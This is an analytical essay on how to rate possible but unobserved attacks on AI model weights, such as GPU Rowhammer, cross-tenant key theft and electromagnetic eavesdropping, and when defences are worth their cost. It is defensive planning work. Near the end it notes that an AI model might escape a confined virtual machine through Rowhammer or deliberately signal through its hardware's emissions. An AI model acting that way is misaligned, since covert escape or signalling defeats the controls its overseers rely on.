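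Both papers are about criminals who attack large numbers of people, and leave out advanced attackers who pursue a chosen target. An earlier paper on the same idea, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and colleagues, 2015), explains that a general model of spies is hard to build because their motives and targets are unpredictable and there is little or no data to test such a model. Florêncio and Herley note that someone who wants one particular victim will look for that victim's weakest defence, and can exploit even a slight weakness.

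Herley (2010) argues in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* that attackers who put effort into each victim need targets whose value is visible and highly concentrated. Model weights fit that description well, since everyone knows which few companies have the best models.

### What changes when the easy routes close

An attack can become attractive without getting any better. In this invented example, a thief chooses between phishing and a side channel:

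| Attack | Chance of success | Cost | Expected profit if the weights are worth $100 million to the thief | Expected profit if they are worth $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, before the company improves its defences | 50% | $0.1 million | $49.9 million | $4.9 million |
| Phishing, afterwards | 5% | $0.1 million | $4.9 million | $0.4 million |
| Side channel | 30% | $5 million | $25 million | A loss of $2 million |

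At first, phishing is both cheaper and more likely to succeed than the side channel, so it is the better choice however much the weights are worth. No thief would use the side channel, so even perfect detection would find no cases of its use. After the company improves its defences against phishing, the side channel becomes the better choice for any thief who values the weights at more than about $20 million, even though the side channel itself hasn't changed.

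Real attackers have more than two options, and many would try bribery next. RAND's experts rated it well above side channels for both criminal syndicates and standard state operations, so a company that had stopped only phishing probably wouldn't face side-channel attacks next. The record of past attacks becomes seriously misleading for a company that has also made it difficult to attack through bribery, stolen passwords and ordinary software flaws.

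A similar calculation shows how little silence may reveal about whether an attack works. Let f be the initial estimate that the attack is workable, and u the chance that somebody would have used a workable version by now. The chance that it is workable, given no reports, is

f(1 − ud) ÷ (1 − fud)

Suppose the attack has a 50% chance of being workable (f) and any use of it has a 90% chance of being detected (d). If attackers had every reason to use a workable attack, so that u is 90%, the absence of reported use lowers the chance that it is workable to 16%. If they had easier options and u is only 10%, the chance falls only to 48%. In the second case, a planner who took the lack of reports as a sign that the attack doesn't work would be making a serious mistake.

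Companies that move up RAND's security levels tend to block the easy attacks first. As their defences improve, the record of attacks on ordinary companies therefore becomes less useful for judging their own risks.

Making an attack easier has a similar effect. In the model by Allodi and colleagues, an attacker who can build exploits with almost no effort might use any vulnerability at any time. In their data, attackers used two vulnerabilities in the same version of Internet Explorer, although the model implied that one would be enough. This apparent exception fits the model because the public exploit code for one was a rearrangement of the code for the other, with different variable names. If AI makes it similarly easy to adapt a processor attack to a new machine, the absence of reported attacks from the years when this took months of expert work will count for less.

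### The case against arguing from secrecy

If states hide their attacks and hold others in reserve, then even a long record with no reported attacks could not count against the case for a side-channel defence. A planner could use the same argument to justify any fear.

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) explains why this problem affects the whole field. A successful attack proves that a system is insecure, but nothing can prove that it is secure, since an attack may still come. The claim that a defence is necessary therefore can't be refuted, because that would take a system that lacks the defence and is known to be secure. Herley used a six-letter lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but anyone who considers such a password unsafe can reply that the attack hasn't happened yet.

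Defences therefore accumulate, since a newly discovered attack can add one to the list but no observation can justify removing any. Planners also have no good way to rank them, because each rests on assumptions that nobody can test. The combined effort required can become absurd. For example, someone with 100 accounts who followed the advice to use a different password for each would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, even if the passwords were only moderately strong. Herley compares this to learning 1,362 digits of pi.

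Herley also objects to conditions such as "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", because they are so loosely defined that nobody can convincingly argue that a real case meets them. The argument that a state would hide its use of an attack is similarly loose, because people who believe the attack is in use can treat a discovered case as confirmation and the lack of one as successful hiding.

Mistakes of this kind are expensive, as NATO countries found with their shielding. In the IEEE interview *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness* (2017), Herley said that much of the standard advice on passwords was wrong, and that this took decades to discover because its supporters had cut themselves off from feedback.

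The most dangerous version of the argument treats the absence of reports as evidence of a threat. Yudkowsky's *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* gives an example from February 1942, before the United States interned Japanese Americans. At a congressional hearing, a questioner pointed out to the California politician Earl Warren that Japanese Americans had committed no sabotage. Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation" and suggested that the saboteurs were waiting for the right moment.

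By Bayes' theorem, a complete lack of sabotage can't be evidence that saboteurs are present. Saboteurs might well wait, but a complete lack of sabotage is still more likely if there are none. Similarly, even if an attacker's secrecy explains the lack of reports, that lack can't make secret use more likely than it seemed before. In the formula for secret use, the result is never higher than p, whatever the value of d.

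### What secret use should leave behind

Herley accepts that a defence may be valuable even if people who lack it seem to do just as well. Lifeboats make no difference to passengers unless the ship sinks. Attackers may ignore a weakness because they have an easier route. And if an attack hits one user in a million each year, researchers would have to watch millions of users for several years to see whether a defence helped. All three points apply to the theft of model weights, and so few companies hold the most valuable weights that nobody could ever usefully compare those with a defence to those without it.

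Herley's remedy is to state the conditions under which a defence should make an observable difference. Someone who claims that an attack is in secret use can do something similar by naming what else should be true if the claim is right, and lowering the estimate if it turns out to be false. There are at least three places to look:

- Procurement: an agency that uses an attack regularly has to buy or build equipment, train people and find places to work from. The CIA bought a flat in Montevideo.
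- Defensive standards: governments that know an attack works often protect their own systems against it, as the NSA did with differential cryptanalysis.
- Traces: sooner or later someone may find a device (such as the hidden antenna in Japan), a piece of malware or a stolen key in use.

How much each sign should change an estimate depends on how much more often it would appear if the attack were in use than if it were not. Suppose governments adopt a defensive standard for 90% of the attacks in secret use and for 60% of those that nobody uses. If the estimated chance that an attack is in use were 19%, finding a standard would raise it only to 26%, because governments often prepare for attacks that never come. Finding no standard would lower the 19% estimate to about 6%.

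With procurement records, by contrast, finding one changes the estimate much more than finding none. Suppose purchase records leak for 30% of the attacks in secret use and for 2% of the rest. Finding such a record would raise the estimate from 19% to 78%, while finding none would lower it only to about 15%. A planner should therefore give more weight to a missing standard than to an existing one, and shouldn't be much reassured by a lack of leaked purchase orders. These percentages are invented, but it would be reasonable to ask anyone who claims secret use for their own estimates.

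A claim about many attacks is easier to test than a claim about one. Suppose someone believes that each of 300 published processor attacks has a 20% chance of being in secret use, and that the use of each such attack has a 5% chance of becoming public. Then about 60 of the attacks would be in use, and about three of those uses should have become public. If the attacks are independent, the chance of seeing no public case is only about 5%. If there were none, that person should lower one of the two estimates or explain why the same cause would keep the use of any of the 300 from becoming public.

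### Two test cases

All 17 known frameworks for attacking isolated networks used USB drives. Malware that sends data out of such a network by sound or radio would also leave a program that analysts could examine. States presumably wanted to hide their USB malware too, so anyone who believes they secretly use sound or radio has to explain why they would hide that malware so much better.

Suppose each framework has an independent 50% chance of eventually becoming public. If attackers had built three that used sound or radio, there would be an 87.5% chance of at least one becoming public, so the absence of any report would lower a 20% estimate that they had built three to about 3%. Future discoveries could also test the belief. If the next 17 frameworks that analysts examine also rely on USB drives, the largest share of sound or radio frameworks consistent with the record will fall from 16%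 to about 8%, but only if the frameworks analysts find are typical of the rest.

The sceptics are probably right about this attack for now. But the absence of reported use is less reassuring for a company that has disabled all its USB ports, because that company has closed the route that every known framework used.

The absence of reports proves much less about the theft of a key from a neighbouring virtual machine, which Hertogh's team demonstrated on Google Cloud, because the attacker reads the victim's memory without planting anything on the victim's machine. If the probability of detection is 5%, the absence of reports lowers an estimated 20% probability of use only to 19%. Sceptics therefore can't use the lack of known victims to argue that nobody has tried it, though those who suspect secret use still need a reason for starting at 20%.

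Because the attack needs an older Intel processor and many hours of work, a cloud company could search its rental records for customers who repeatedly rented such machines and kept them busy for that long, although many innocent customers would fit the same pattern. Defenders could also leave decoy keys in the memory of shared machines and watch for anyone who tries to use them, which would reveal a theft that might otherwise have left no trace. If nobody tried the decoys for several years, that would be fair evidence that criminals weren't stealing keys indiscriminately from other customers on the same machines. It would be much weaker evidence that no spy was reading a single company's memory, knowing which keys were real.

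## How should a rating treat an attack that is possible but unobserved?

A rating should record three things separately: how likely a class of attacker is to succeed if they try the attack, how strong the evidence is, and how likely anyone is to choose the attack. A patch, a new experiment and a first victim can each affect these differently, so a single score can change without showing why. Whether to pay for a defence is a separate decision, because it also depends on the size of the loss and how long the defence takes to build.

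### Five possible rules

The strictest rule is to count only attacks with known victims, as CISA does in its catalogue. Anyone can check the result, and nobody spends money defending against an attack that exists only in research papers. The rule fails when victims can't notice the attack. In 1970 it would have given no weight to eavesdropping on cipher machines, which British intelligence had already used against embassies in London. It also leaves the first victim undefended, and a single theft of model weights may do most of the damage because the company can't get the copy back.

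A planner could instead count any credible demonstration. CVSS does nearly this when users leave its exploit maturity setting blank. The rule covers attacks that may be in use secretly, but it gives every published attack equal weight. A company that followed it would worry as much about its computers' speakers as about its USB ports, although every known framework for attacking isolated networks used USB drives.

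Much depends on what "credible" means. Hahn and colleagues set four conditions for a proof of concept in EMB3D:

- The attack has its intended effect on a realistic target.
- An attacker could obtain the information it requires.
- Its assumptions about the surroundings and about people's behaviour are reasonable.
- The researchers provide solid supporting material, such as a recording, code or full documentation.

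An attack can meet these conditions for one target and fail them for another. The attack that recovers weights from NVIDIA's small Jetson modules probably meets them for a robot that an attacker can buy and take apart. It fails the first condition for a large data-centre accelerator, because nobody has shown that it works on one.

A compromise is to discount an attack according to its evidence grade, for example by counting a laboratory demonstration as a quarter of an observed use. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Question 2*, part of a guide to threat modelling, uses a related method that places each technique on a grid, with signs that the attack could work on one axis ("theory") and signs that attackers use it on the other ("evidence"). In its example, stealing patient data over Bluetooth from a fictional medical device meets six of seven theory factors but only one of five evidence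 factors, so it gets medium priority.

The grid makes planners consider both kinds of information, but its counts need careful interpretation. Three of the seven theory factors measure the importance of the data or component under attack, so a high count doesn't necessarily mean the attack works well. Some of the evidence factors cover only the last 30 or 90 days, so a spy agency's attack that stays hidden for years would never earn those points.

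Discounting by grade can also rank attacks in the wrong order. The key theft on Google Cloud was a production demonstration, but Google has since fixed the flaw. The $50 circuit board that defeats memory encryption has only a laboratory grade, yet affected servers remain vulnerable. For a dishonest technician, the circuit board attack is now more feasible than the key theft, even though the evidence for it is weaker. Weak evidence is a good reason to give a wider range, but it doesn't always justify a lower number.

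RAND's rating of an attack depends on the attacker class, which accounts for differences in skill, money and access. This works less well when members of one class have very different access. RAND's OC3 class includes both outside hackers and disgruntled employees, and the OC3 score reflects only whoever is most capable of the attack. If a company has taken strong precautions against its own technicians, the score doesn't show how much of the risk remains.

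The last option is to publish separate fields for an attack's feasibility, its evidence grade and how likely attackers are to choose it. NIST's 2012 risk guide and EMB3D each separate some of these. But a planner with 38 attack vectors and one budget still has to combine the fields, and two planners may combine them differently.

Likelihood of choice is the hardest field to fill in because it depends on which easier routes a company has closed, and RAND can't know that for every company. RAND could publish an evidence grade and a feasibility range for each attacker class, and let companies estimate likelihood of choice themselves. This seems the best of the five rules because planners who disagree can at least see which estimate they disagree about.

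### From a demonstration to a score

A planner can turn a published demonstration into a feasibility score in five steps:

1. State exactly what the researchers obtained, and on what equipment.
2. List every precondition, including any that the researchers met simply by owning the machine.
3. Work out which preconditions the target removes.
4. Estimate the work, equipment and access that an attacker would still need.
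5. Compare this with the resources of each attacker class, and give a range with a reason.

An attack's preconditions are sometimes easier to meet than they sound. The attack in *GPUBreach* needed error correction (ECC) to be off, and the researchers found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

In the third step, the rater must distinguish between removing a precondition and making it harder to meet. ECC seemed to remove one until GPUThor overcame it on an A6000. Keeping untrusted code off the GPU is a stronger defence, because Lin and colleagues, like earlier GPU Rowhammer researchers, assume the attacker can run programs there. If the target completely removes a precondition that every known version of the attack needs, the score should be close to zero.

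Hahn and colleagues assume for the fourth step that attackers can get their own copy of a device and practise on it. This assumption is reasonable for a graphics card that anyone can buy, but less so for an accelerator that a company designs for its own use.

A rating should use the cost of one more operation, because the attacker may already have the tools. RAND gives the example of a flaw for taking over the Chrome browser that costs an estimated $500,000 to buy or develop. If an agency used it in ten operations, each one's share would be $50,000.

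### Why multiplying the steps can mislead

Multiplying the probabilities of an attack's steps gives the probability of the whole attack only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose an attack has five steps, and half of all teams can do each one. About 3% of teams can do all five if the skills are unrelated, but 50% can if the same expert teams can do every step and the others can do none.

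Multiplying can also give too high an estimate. Suppose half of a company's machines are shared with outsiders and half hold valuable keys. Multiplying the two shares gives a quarter of the machines in both groups, but a careful company would keep its keys off the shared machines, so the true figure could be zero.

Retries cause a different problem, because their effect depends on why attempts fail. An attack with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. But if half of all targets are vulnerable and each attempt on a vulnerable target has a 10% chance, the average success rate is also 5%. Fifty attempts on one target then succeed at least once only about 50% of the time, because retries don't help against a target that isn't vulnerable.

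Detection limits retries too. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and a separate 5% chance of ending the operation because someone notices, an attacker who keeps trying will succeed only half the time.

It is better to estimate the chance that the target is vulnerable, then the chance that a given class of attacker would succeed against a vulnerable target with as many attempts as it could realistically make. RAND scores whole operations, so its scores should account for repeated attempts.

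### Three worked ratings

The ratings below are for an invented AI company. They give the chance that one operation would succeed if it chose the attack, including any retries and the work of gaining access. **All the percentages are illustrative judgements, not measurements.**

### GPU Rowhammer on a shared card

The company lets staff and contractors share RTX A6000 cards for small experiments. ECC is on, and so is the IOMMU, which limits the memory a GPU can reach. The attacker wants full control of the host computer, which holds passwords for other systems. The evidence grade is laboratory demonstration.

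Because the cards are shared, many people can run code on them, which is the attack's hardest precondition. The attacker still needs several days on one card and a rare triple bit flip.

| Class | Chance of success | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OC3 | 5–25% | An insider can already run code and adapt the published method, but may never find a usable flip |
| OC4 | 15–50% | The team can practise on many cards of the same model and try several of the company's |
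| OC5 | 25–70% | Years of work could produce better access patterns, but some cards may still resist |

The estimate depends as much on the details of the target as on the attacker. With ECC off, the OC3 range might rise to 40–75%. If the company used accelerators with high-bandwidth memory and ran only approved code on them, the range might fall below 1%, because no published attack works under those conditions.

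### Key theft between cloud tenants

The company runs its software-building service on ordinary virtual machines at a large cloud provider, which has fixed the flaw used on Google Cloud. An attacker who stole a key from the service's memory could get into internal systems. To steal it, the attacker needs a virtual machine on the same host as the company's and a leak that is new or that the provider has missed.

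The evidence grade needs a note explaining that the original attack has a production grade, but the rating is for a successor that nobody has demonstrated on this provider. The original attack's success does show that such leaks can survive years of defensive work.

| Class | Chance of success | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OC3 | 1–10% | A small expert team could find a new leak within months, but would also have to reach the right host |
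| OC4 | 5–30% | Specialists can search for leaks full time and rent many machines to get near the target |
| OC5 | 20–60% | The attacker may already hold an unpublished leak, and could recruit someone at the provider to help with placement |

Renting whole machines would bring all three ranges close to zero for this route, but a bribed employee of the provider could still find another route.

### Electromagnetic key recovery near a data centre

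The company's data centre is on a fenced site, 120 metres from the nearest public road. The attacker wants to recover an encryption key from a server's radio emissions. Researchers have recovered a key this way from a laptop in the next room, but the software's developers have since blocked their method. The attack is graded as laboratory for the laptop but only as theoretical for this server.

| Class | Chance of success | Reason |
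|---|---|---|
| OC3 | 0–3% | An outsider would have to separate one server's faint signal from thousands, while an insider could get closer but would have to develop a new attack |
| OC4 | 1–10% | Specialists could study the same model of server and recruit someone to plant a receiver inside |
| OC5 | 5–35% | These agencies have decades of secret experience, and public research can't show how far it extends |

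The OC5 range is wide because the evidence is thin. An office in a shared building would need its own rating.

RAND's side-channel vector can cover both cloud key theft and electromagnetic eavesdropping, and Nevo uses the same vector in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Splitting the vector would make the scores more useful, particularly for companies that have removed the preconditions for one attack but not the other.

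RAND's cut-off for a score of 1 is a 20% chance of success, which also falls inside several of these ranges. Two planners could therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether RAND's rule requires a defence.

### When a defence is worth its cost

The decision to defend should depend on how much loss the defence prevents. Let p be the annual probability of a theft, L the loss if it happens and C the annual cost of the defence. The defence is worth buying when

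(p without the defence − p with it) × L > C

Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that someone will try an attack, and a 5% chance that the attempt will succeed. The annual probability of a successful attack is then 0.5%. If a defence cuts this to 0.1% and a theft would cost $1 billion, the defence prevents an average loss of $4 million a year. It is worth buying if it costs less than that per year, even though an attack with a 5% chance of success scores only 1 on RAND's scale.

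Under the formula, even an attack with a 50% chance of success may not justify any spending on defense if nobody is likely to try it.

The probability should cover theft by any route, because a thief who meets one defence may try something else. If a quarter of the thefts that the defence blocks would succeed through bribery instead, the defence's value falls from $4 million to $3 million.

L is hard to estimate. A company would naturally count its own losses, but a stolen model could also harm people who have no connection with the company. RAND similarly says that a company's responsibility may extend beyond its own financial interests. A company that counts only its own losses will tend to spend too little on security, which is an argument for outside standards.

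If L is large enough, however, almost any defence appears worthwhile. A planner can limit this problem by using the same L for every defence against weight theft. Their ranking then depends only on how much each one reduces the probability of theft per dollar.

### Defences that take years to build

A slow defence can be worth starting on weaker evidence than a fast one. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a company will turn out to need radio shielding. Building it into a new data centre costs $5 million. Adding it later costs $20 million and takes two years, during which the company faces a 2% annual chance of a $1 billion loss. That adds an expected loss of $40 million. The expected cost of waiting is

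30% × ($20 million + $40 million) = $18 million

Building now is much cheaper, and would be so as long as the chance of needing the shielding was above about 8%.

Now suppose the defence is a software change that takes only a month and costs $5 million whenever the company makes it. The expected loss during that month is about $1.7 million. With a 30% chance of needing the change, the expected cost of waiting is 30% × $6.7 million, or about $2 million. The company should wait unless that chance is above 75%. These figures are invented, and the comparison holds only if the company learns immediately that it needs the change. Waiting is more dangerous if the attack leaves no trace.

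Hahn and colleagues use similar reasoning for embedded devices, which they say must withstand expected future threats as well as current ones because they stay in service for so long. The same applies to AI accelerators, since their makers have to include some security features before finalising the chip's design.

A company can sometimes give itself more time to respond without paying for the whole defence, for example by choosing a site with more space around the buildings or leaving room for shielded racks.

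### Exotic attacks and basic defences

Spending on defenses against exotic attacks can do harm if it takes money and staff away from more common problems. Suppose a company could cut its annual chance of theft from 10% to 4% by spending $3 million a year on better login security and staff monitoring. That is a reduction of two percentage points per million dollars. A shielding project that costs $4 million and cuts the chance by 0.4 percentage points achieves only a twentieth as much per dollar.

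Leading AI companies may still have a lot of basic security work to do. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report from December in which two people familiar with the matter said both companies were at or just below SL3, the level that should keep out criminal syndicates but not skilled state hackers. Defences against emanations first appear at SL4, so these companies probably have better uses for most of their next security spending.

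Hahn and colleagues advise manufacturers to adopt foundational mitigations before more advanced ones, unless the advanced one fully replaces the foundational one. For AI companies, the main exception is a defence that takes a long time to put in place. A company may be choosing a data-centre site this year while it is still improving its passwords, and it can't easily move the building later.

### What the new standards require

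The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, works with AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. It wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the group's first draft, covers only measures that companies must plan years ahead.

The draft lists side channels among the threats but doesn't mention Rowhammer. It gives no attack a probability or an evidence grade. In practice, its authors treat electromagnetic eavesdropping as feasible for OC5 attackers and require a defence. Their other requirements remove or weaken the preconditions for several exotic attacks at once:

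| Requirement | Effect on the attacker |
|---|---|
| Only tested and signed code may run on systems with direct access to the weights | Makes it hard to run a Rowhammer or cache-timing program there |
| The network has no outside connections | Prevents outsiders from renting space beside the company |
| Buildings have radio shielding and filtered power, and racks that process the weights have their own shielding | Weakens the signals that reach a receiver |
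| Accelerators resist tampering, and nobody enters secure areas alone | Makes it harder to attach a probe or circuit board |
| Hardware limits how fast data can leave the weight systems | Prevents a thief from copying the weights quickly over the network |

The limit on outgoing data is particularly useful against a thief with a stolen key. At 100,000 bits per second, sending out a terabyte of weights would take about two and a half years. Sending out the key would take less than three milliseconds, so the limit protects the weights but not the key. Thiergart and colleagues haven't yet set a figure for the limit, and they note that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave.

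Removing preconditions also helps against attacks that nobody has invented yet. But the rule about signed code applies only to the systems that can reach the weights. Elsewhere on the network, AI models may use confined physical or virtual machines to run experiments that humans haven't fully reviewed. A new Rowhammer attack could matter there if it let a program escape its virtual machine, so this part of the network needs its own rating.

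The shielding requirement is harder to assess. Racks that process the weights must have 100 decibels of shielding over a wide range of frequencies, which lets through only one ten-billionth of a signal's power. With 20 decibels of shielding, a receiver in open space must be ten times closer to pick up the signal. Equipment that needs 1,200 metres of clearance without shielding would need only 120 metres with it, which a large fenced site could provide. The case for 100 decibels therefore depends mainly on the possibility of receivers inside the building, or of secret methods far better than the public ones.

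Thiergart and colleagues present the racks as an additional layer inside a shielded building. They also suggest that an advanced AI model might deliberately send messages by altering its hardware's emissions. They leave open whether racks need the full 100 decibels, and say new evidence may change the requirements. Shielding the building now is easier to justify than shielding the racks, because the company can replace racks much sooner than walls.

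More widely used standards recommend far less protection. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a review by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, found that outside classified sites, current data-centre standards rarely recommend enough protection against emanations. It suggests starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and adapting them to AI training. By contrast, a draft outline from NIST (2026) for organisations that use predictive AI assumes controls for moderate-impact systems. Those controls may be sensible for an ordinary business, but the outline isn't designed for companies that need to protect frontier weights from states.

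A company could end up with full shielding or almost none, depending on which of these documents it follows. If the SL5 Task Force published the precondition that each control removes and the evidence behind it, companies could more easily judge which measures they need.

### When to rate an attack again

Some events should prompt a new rating immediately:

| Event | What to change | Example |
|---|---|---|
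| An attack no longer needs a precondition | Raise feasibility | GPUThor overcame ECC on an A6000 |
| An operator fixes the flaw | Lower feasibility, and note that the evidence is for the old version | Google fixed the flaw behind the key theft on its cloud |
| Researchers succeed on a live service | Raise the evidence grade and narrow the range | The token theft on Cloudflare |
| Someone releases a working tool | Raise feasibility, especially for weaker attackers | Copies of the CANVAS Spectre attack reached a public website |
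| A first victim comes to light | Raise the evidence grade, and the likelihood of choice for similar attackers | The forged French bank cards |
| The company closes an easier route | Raise the likelihood of choice | It disables its USB ports |
| The company buys new hardware | Check every precondition again | It replaces its graphics cards with accelerators that use high-bandwidth memory |

Ratings should be able to fall as well as rise, or the list of required defences will only grow. A planner should also test a new tool before raising a score, since many supposed proofs of concept contain no working exploit.

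Newer hardware isn't always safer. *GPUHammer* (2025) notes that the number of row activations needed to flip a bit has been falling in ordinary computer memory, and that tests put it at about 20,000 for HBM2, an older type of high-bandwidth memory. At the time, nobody had published comparable tests of the newer HBM2e and HBM3. A company that buys accelerators with those memories should therefore give its threat rating as a wide range until someone tests them.

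Some changes happen too gradually for any single event to prompt a review. For example, AI may slowly reduce the work of adapting an attack, or a company may come to have a much more valuable model. If each rating expired after about a year, planners would have to check it even without such an event.
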